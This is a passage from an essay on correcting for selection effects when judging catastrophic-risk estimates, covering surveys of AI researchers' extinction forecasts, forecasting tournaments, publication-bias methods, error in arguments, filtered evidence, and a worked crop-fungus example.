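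A threefold bias therefore looks unlikely, though nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisers. A ratio of 1.5 is much harder to rule out, and it would change the headline result. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 48%, and the median researcher's probability would be slightly below 5%. The finding that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously is more secure, because it would hold even with a threefold bias.

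### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

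This is compatible with the earlier survey, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents could also give only one answer, so the survey didn't record their second-greatest worry. A further 4% named keeping AI under human control and 1% named human disempowerment, so the share whose main worry was close to the subject of Grace's questions could be as high as 8%.

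More people were also missing from this survey than from Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they had emailed. (The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.) They accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical AI researchers. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result.

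Their objection is convincing if people treat the 5% median as a measurement of the danger. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers are not reliable forecasters. The objection is less convincing if we only want to know what researchers believe. Asking for probabilities revealed plenty of uncertainty, since 64% of Grace's respondents gave some chance both to extremely good outcomes and to extremely bad ones. Grace also says people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and her survey is good evidence against that.

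Survey results also depend on the question asked. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target group took part. Someone could cite the 36% to show that AI researchers are worried, or the 3% to show that they are not.

### Paying people to persuade one another

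The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which titotal cited because few participants changed their minds, comes closer to the experiment that Trammell's argument requires. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting near-term events. They spent months debating how likely various catastrophes were and could earn money by persuading one another, so the superforecasters had a reason to study the arguments even if they had found them unconvincing before.

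Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14.0% |

The median estimate from people who study existential risk in general was more than twelve times that of the superforecasters. The existential risk group had only 15 people, compared with 88 superforecasters and 59 experts in the other two groups combined. The intervals for the AI experts and the superforecasters overlap slightly, so the difference between those two groups is less certain than it appears from the medians.

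The two sides did not converge after months of debate. If the superforecasters had given low estimates only because they didn't know the arguments, the debate should have raised their estimates. The continued disagreement counts against the idea that anyone who engages with the arguments will become worried, and also against the idea that specialists are worried only because nobody has shown them the objections.

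The result is weaker evidence about whether the arguments are sound. If Trammell is right, selection had already removed people who found the case for worry weak from the pool of specialists. It may also have removed people who found the case strong from the pool of superforecasters. Few of the people left in either group would be easy to persuade. A better test would be to recruit people who had never considered the subject and pay them to study it, but this would be expensive, and someone would have to choose what they read.

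The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and the answers of any such panel depend on who sits on it. Membership could matter twice if a panel had to forecast whether most of its own members will agree by 2100 that AI has "disempowered" humanity, because the members would make the forecast and their opinions would also decide whether it came true. A panel of people who are hard to alarm could reasonably give a lower probability than another panel, even if both expected the same future.

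### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest differences came from changing the format in which people gave their answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, cites a survey of the public that the institute published alongside the tournament in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for the risk from AI, and say that the respondents were college graduates.

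By comparison, the estimates of the most and least worried groups in the tournament differed by a factor of about 12. The public's 5% is therefore very weak evidence even of what the public believes.

The lower answer isn't obviously better. A 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 is about one in a billion per year, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That answer therefore implies that humanity is about a thousand times safer than an ordinary mammal species, even with nuclear weapons. People who gave it may have picked a number that looked small beside the examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. People who answer in percentages may instead answer too high, because they tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100.

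Grace doubts that the 5% median among AI researchers has the same cause. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many of her respondents wrote 10% or more, which is unlikely to be a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. If thinking about unlikely events made people lower their estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI's impacts should have given lower figures, but theirs were slightly higher.

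These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but even a much smaller effect could outweigh everything known about who answered. If the format changed researchers' estimates tenfold, a median of 5% could become 0.5%. The experiment on the public changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. A survey could test this by randomly assigning AI researchers to four groups that answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

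## How should a reader correct for the selection?

Readers can correct for selection if they treat papers that reassure them the same way as papers that alarm them. Few can run an experiment on how a survey worded its questions, and most have only a paper about some danger, perhaps a few replies to it, and a vague idea of what people decided not to write. The corrections are rough because they depend on numbers nobody has measured, but readers can usually see which guess affects the result most.

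### Twelve papers against and two in favour

A reader can correct for the selection by dividing the number of papers on each side by the chance that someone who reached that conclusion would publish. Suppose twelve papers criticise an argument and two support it. If someone who finds a fault has a 6% chance of publishing a paper about it, and someone who finds none has a 0.5% chance of publishing anything, this gives 12/0.06 = 200 people who found a fault and 2/0.005 = 400 who didn't. Two thirds of the people who examined the argument then found nothing wrong with it, even though six in seven of the papers criticise it.

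If readers who found no fault published 2% of the time instead of 0.5%, there would be only 100 of them, and two thirds of all readers would have found a fault. A small change in a rate that nobody knows therefore reverses the conclusion.

The share of readers who found a fault depends only on the ratio between the two rates:

| How many times likelier fault-finders are to publish | Share of readers who found a fault |
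|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 81% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 33% |
| 30 | 17% |

The survey of political scientists suggested a ratio of roughly 1.4 for large replications. The ratio for philosophical replies is probably much higher.

Chance also matters when the counts are this small. If 400 people each have a 0.5% chance of publishing, they produce two papers on average, but 13% of the time they produce none. The same correction would then give an estimate of zero readers who found no fault. Even a perfect correction only counts opinions, and some of those will be mistaken, as with the thirty readers of a sound argument.

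The economists Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show how to estimate the ratio from data. One of their methods uses experiments that other researchers have repeated in the same way on new people. If results had no effect on publication, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a strong original with a weak repeat would be as common as a weak original with a strong repeat. In symbols,

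f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a)

where f(a, b) is how often an original result of a comes with a repeat result of b, and p(a) is the chance of publication for a result of a. If strong originals with weak repeats are ten times as common as the reverse, strong results must have been ten times as likely to reach print. Applied to large replication projects in economics and psychology, the method suggests that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as the rest.

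Their other method compares small studies with large ones, so it needs no replications. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with more noise, and any other difference suggests selection. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with no significant result. In research on deworming and children's weight, studies without a significant effect seemed more likely to be published, although the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no selection. A reader therefore can't assume that selection always favours the more dramatic finding.

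Even with ideal data, these methods can estimate only the ratio of the publication rates. Rates of 6% and 0.5% give the same result as rates of 12% and 1%, so a reader can't tell how many people looked at an argument and published nothing.

These methods also need many comparable studies. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) explain in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that researchers who want to combine studies must start with a common question and put every result on a common scale. Refutations of the doomsday argument have no common scale, and nobody can give one of them a standard error. Andrews and Kasy also warn that their first method may fail if replications are published only when they "debunk" the original, and a reader of refutations has to worry about the same kind of selection. Without a way to estimate the rates, the twelve papers and the two are weak evidence,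 and a reader would do better to read one of them.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A paper that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a mistake in the argument is usually much larger than one in a billion. They allow for it with a standard formula:

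P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A is the claim that the paper's argument is sound. P(X|A) is the paper's estimate of the risk. P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument is unsound, which is roughly what the reader would have estimated without the paper.

Suppose the argument has only a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 0.1% if it is. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the paper's figure. The total would still be about one in a million if the paper's figure were one in a trillion.

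When the paper's figure is one in a billion, doubt about its argument is more likely to raise a reader's estimate of the risk than to lower it, because almost any other figure is higher.

Ord and his colleagues think 0.1% is an optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study attributed 62% of retractions to honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. They acknowledge that the hard sciences may make fewer mistakes than applied ones. A paper can also contain a serious flaw and still reach roughly the right answer, so the bound is less secure.

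"Probing the Improbable" suggests judging a paper's theory, model and calculations separately. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being good enough.

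Before a particle accelerator called the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated the risk that it would create a kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. They put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk they had calculated.

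Part of the safety case overlooked the observation selection effect in the Earth's survival so far. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. The risk was still tiny after their correction, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't by itself show that there is a danger.

Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the risk of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with that report.

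A physicist could reasonably reply that 0.15% is not low. An error in a safety report doesn't make black holes dangerous, and there was little reason to think they were. If the risk given an error is 1 in a million, the error adds only 1 in 10 billion to the total. Ord and his colleagues are right that someone should argue for the risk given an error rather than assume it, because the answer depends almost entirely on it.

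The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose a paper puts a risk at 50%, its argument has a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if the argument is unsound. The corrected estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 11%.

It would be unfair to treat reassuring arguments as 99.9% reliable and alarming ones as 20% reliable in general. The higher figure suits a short calculation from well-tested physics, and the lower one suits a long argument with several doubtful steps. Either kind of argument can reach either conclusion:

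| Paper's estimate | Chance the argument is sound | Risk if it is not | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 11% |

A speculative argument for safety barely changes a reader's view of the risk. The most useful questions are therefore how bad things could be if a reassuring paper is wrong, and how likely an alarming paper's argument is to be right. A reader who has already moved an extreme estimate towards a prior to allow for possible mistakes should not discount it again for the same mistakes.

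### What would the author have published otherwise?

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

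The same true statement can support different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing them, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker mentioned every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the chance is only 6%. If the speaker wanted you to think the coin favours heads and would have named three heads at random from any sequence with at least three, the chance is 59%.

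A reader can ask what a paper's author would have published if the result had gone the other way. Suppose an institute that studies a danger would publish an alarming paper 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its alarming paper then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a company that profits from the same technology would publish an alarming paper 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% of the time if it were not, the ratio is 10. The company's reassuring papers deserve as little weight as the institute's alarming ones. Ord and colleagues similarly note that someone who hopes for a particular answer may set up a model that produces it, whether they are defending a project or protesting against it.

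None of this requires the author to be dishonest or even biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a juror may discount an expert witness just because a lawyer looked for experts who would help one side. The expert may be fair, but the juror doesn't know how many others the lawyer spoke to first.

Filtering can also make a weak objection count in favour of the argument it attacks. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is paid to persuade you that a box contains a diamond, and who may select facts but not lie. In a comment on his essay, he says that your confidence should rise while this person is talking and drop sharply when they stop, because you then know they have nothing more to offer. Another commenter adds that you learn something before they stop, since people usually begin with their best points. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally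 push you away* models this with a statistical distribution and finds that, if people hold back some of their arguments, an argument against a claim can rationally increase belief in it.

It makes sense to look for the strongest reply to a paper rather than the first one that turns up. Suppose that critics find a convincing objection to 60% of unsound arguments and one that looks convincing to 5% of sound arguments, and otherwise publish a weak objection. A reader who gives an argument a 50% chance of being unsound, then finds that the best published objection is weak, should lower that to about 30%. The drop is justified only if capable people have tried to find a flaw, so one weak blog post against an argument that nobody else has read is very little evidence that the argument is sound.

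Replies to a critique are also worth reading. Someone who stopped at Korb and Oliver's "lousy track record" would think the doomsday argument had failed a fair test, but Bostrom's short reply shows that it had not.

### Ten papers with one source

The value of a second argument for the same conclusion depends on whether it could fail for the same reason as the first. If the paper that reported a risk of one in a billion has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and a second, independent argument is equally good, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The risk if both are flawed is 0.1%, so this possibility adds one in a billion to the reported risk. The corrected risk therefore falls from one in a million with one argument to about two in a billion with both.

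Suppose the two arguments share a theory, and half of the 0.1% comes from the chance that this theory is wrong. Then the corrected risk can't fall below about 1 in 2 million, even if eight more papers use the same theory.

The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used several independent arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

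The same rule applies to alarming papers. If two independent arguments for a 50% risk each have a 20% chance of being sound, there is a 36% chance that at least one is sound, and the corrected risk rises from 11% to about 19%. If the second argument only restates the first, the corrected risk stays at 11%.

A reader can often tell from the methods and references whether two papers are independent. They probably aren't if they take a crucial number from the same source, use the same model, or share an author. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people redo the calculations, and having one team look for danger while another tries to assess the risk objectively. They also suggest testing a model on smaller and more common disasters, where a wrong prediction can show up soon enough for someone to notice.

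### The papers you haven't read

Most readers will have read only a small part of the literature on a risk. In *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), Ballantyne describes Sammy, who formed a view about free will after reading a dozen articles and a couple of books. Years later she sees several dozen books on the subject in a library and realises she hasn't opened most of them. Some of them argue against her view. Ballantyne thinks this should trouble her, because she has probably missed something important and has no reason to think what she read was a fair sample.

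Reading only a little doesn't by itself create this problem. Most people know that smoking causes lung disease, though almost none of them have read the medical research. Sammy would do better with twelve articles on free will that specialists on opposite sides recommended than with twelve drawn at random from everything ever written on the subject, because most of the random ones would be forgettable.

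Unread evidence matters most when capable people have read it and disagree with you. Someone who has read one long report about engineered diseases, and knows that several virologists reject it for reasons she hasn't seen, has good reason to be less sure of its conclusion. The same is true of someone reassured by one confident rebuttal that other virologists reject. Both can improve matters with little effort by asking someone who disagrees with them what to read.

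Some philosophers use well-known examples by Gilbert Harman to show that evidence a person hasn't read can make their belief unjustified. Goldberg objects in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman thought such evidence could only stop a justified belief from counting as knowledge. This disagreement matters less to a reader who gives a risk a probability instead of simply believing in it or not, because the reader can adjust the probability slightly.

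Some arguments are missing because hardly anyone has looked for them. Sempere suspects this is true of the reasons not to worry about AI. A reader can only spend some time trying to think of the missing arguments, and allow for the possibility that there are others they haven't thought of.

### Can a reader dismiss anything this way?

A reader who knows about these selection effects could misuse them to reject any paper. They could dismiss an alarming paper because it came from an institute that needs donors, a reassuring one because it came from a company with something to sell, and a refutation because it came from an academic who needed a publication. Yudkowsky warns in his essay against using filtering this way, as a "Fully General Counterargument" that works equally well against every conclusion and so can't help anyone choose between them.

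People are also bad at applying it fairly. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself. People judge others by their actions but themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. They also tend to assume that an objective person would agree with them, so they take disagreement as a sign of bias. In one study, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than its supporters did.

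Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude. A pilot can't tell whether she is short of oxygen by checking whether her thoughts seem clear, because they will seem clear either way, so she needs an instrument. *Bias defended*, a reply to critics of an account of bias, maintains that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist pressure from people who disagree. That may be true, but it is little help to someone who can't tell whether she is biased.

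The best available correction, though a rough one, is to decide how much to discount a paper before knowing its conclusion. A reader can ask a friend to remove the final estimate, then judge how reliable the method is. If that isn't practical, she can imagine that the same method had produced the opposite answer. If she would have given a reassuring version a 60% chance of being sound, she would need to point to a difference in the evidence to justify giving the alarming version 20%.

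A good selection argument can at most return a reader to the estimate she held before reading an alarming paper. Suppose she thinks a risk is 2%, and the paper at first seems five times as likely to appear if the danger is real. Taken at face value, it would raise her estimate to about 9%. If she then learns that the paper would have appeared whether or not the danger was real, its headline is not evidence and she should go back to 2%. She has no reason to go lower, because discrediting evidence of danger doesn't provide evidence of safety.

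Readers should correct for selection when they are relying on something they can't check, such as the number of papers, an author's confidence or a figure from unpublished data. They also need some reason to think the selection was strong, since every paper is selected to some degree. When they can follow the whole argument themselves, as with the nine-month objection to von Foerster's curve, they don't need to consider selection or the author's motives.

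Most papers fall somewhere in between. A reader may be able to check the logic but not the measurements, in which case the author's motives matter only for the measurements. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between new and familiar disputes. Readers who are new to a subject and have heard only one side should expect there to be good points they haven't heard. Readers who have followed a dispute for years probably know their own side's best points already, so a new argument that annoys them is extra evidence, and they can't cancel it by imagining replies that nobody has made.

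Critics have also said that the formula in *Probing the Improbable* proves too much. Nobody can show that dropping a pencil has no chance of destroying the world, so the formula might imply that we should never drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

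### Two papers about a fungus

Imagine two papers about a crop disease. The first, from an institute that studies food catastrophes, gives a 20% chance that a new fungus will destroy most of the world's wheat, rice and maize this century and cause a civilisation-wide catastrophe. The second, a reply by crop scientists, gives a chance of 1 in 100,000. Before reading either, you would have put it at 0.5%.

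A reader might find nine articles that criticise a paper and one that supports it. If people who found a fault in the paper were between 1.4 and 30 times as likely to publish as those who found none, then anywhere from 23% to 87% of the people who read it found one. That range is so wide that the reader can ignore the count.

Neither headline is strong evidence by itself. The institute would probably have written about something else if the fungus had looked harmless, and the crop scientists probably wouldn't have submitted a reply if they had agreed.

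A reader can correct for the selection by reading the arguments. The first paper relies on a strain that infected seedlings of all three crops in a greenhouse. The best objection in the reply is that adult plants resisted the strain in fields. The institute answers correctly that those field tests took place in two dry years, but this doesn't show what would happen in a wet one. The crop scientists calculated their own figure by multiplying the chances of the fungus adapting to each crop as if these were independent, but the greenhouse strain suggests that they aren't.

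Suppose you decide that the first argument has a 10% chance of being sound and the second a 30% chance, which leaves a 60% chance that neither is. You check that you would have said the same if the greenhouse study had been reassuring and the reply alarming. The formula, extended to three cases, gives

0.1 × 20% + 0.3 × 0.001% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%

The plain average of the two published figures would have been 10%, and their average on a log scale about 0.14%. Nearly all of the 2.3% comes from the chance that the first argument is sound. Changing that chance to 5% or 20%, and adjusting the chance that neither paper is right to compensate, would change the answer to 1.3% or 4.3%. Doubling the crop scientists' chance of being right, with the same adjustment, would lower the 2.3% only to about 2.2%. A reader with one more afternoon for the subject would therefore do best to study what happens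 to adult plants in wet years.

Later, a group unconnected to the institute studies old records of crop diseases and also finds a high risk. If that result is four times as likely when the first paper is right as when it is wrong, your estimate should rise from 2.3% to about 6%. If the group had instead found a low risk, and that result were four times as likely when the first paper is wrong, your estimate should fall to about 0.9%. Another paper from the institute about the same seedlings, which it would very likely have published in any case, might raise your estimate only to 2.5%.
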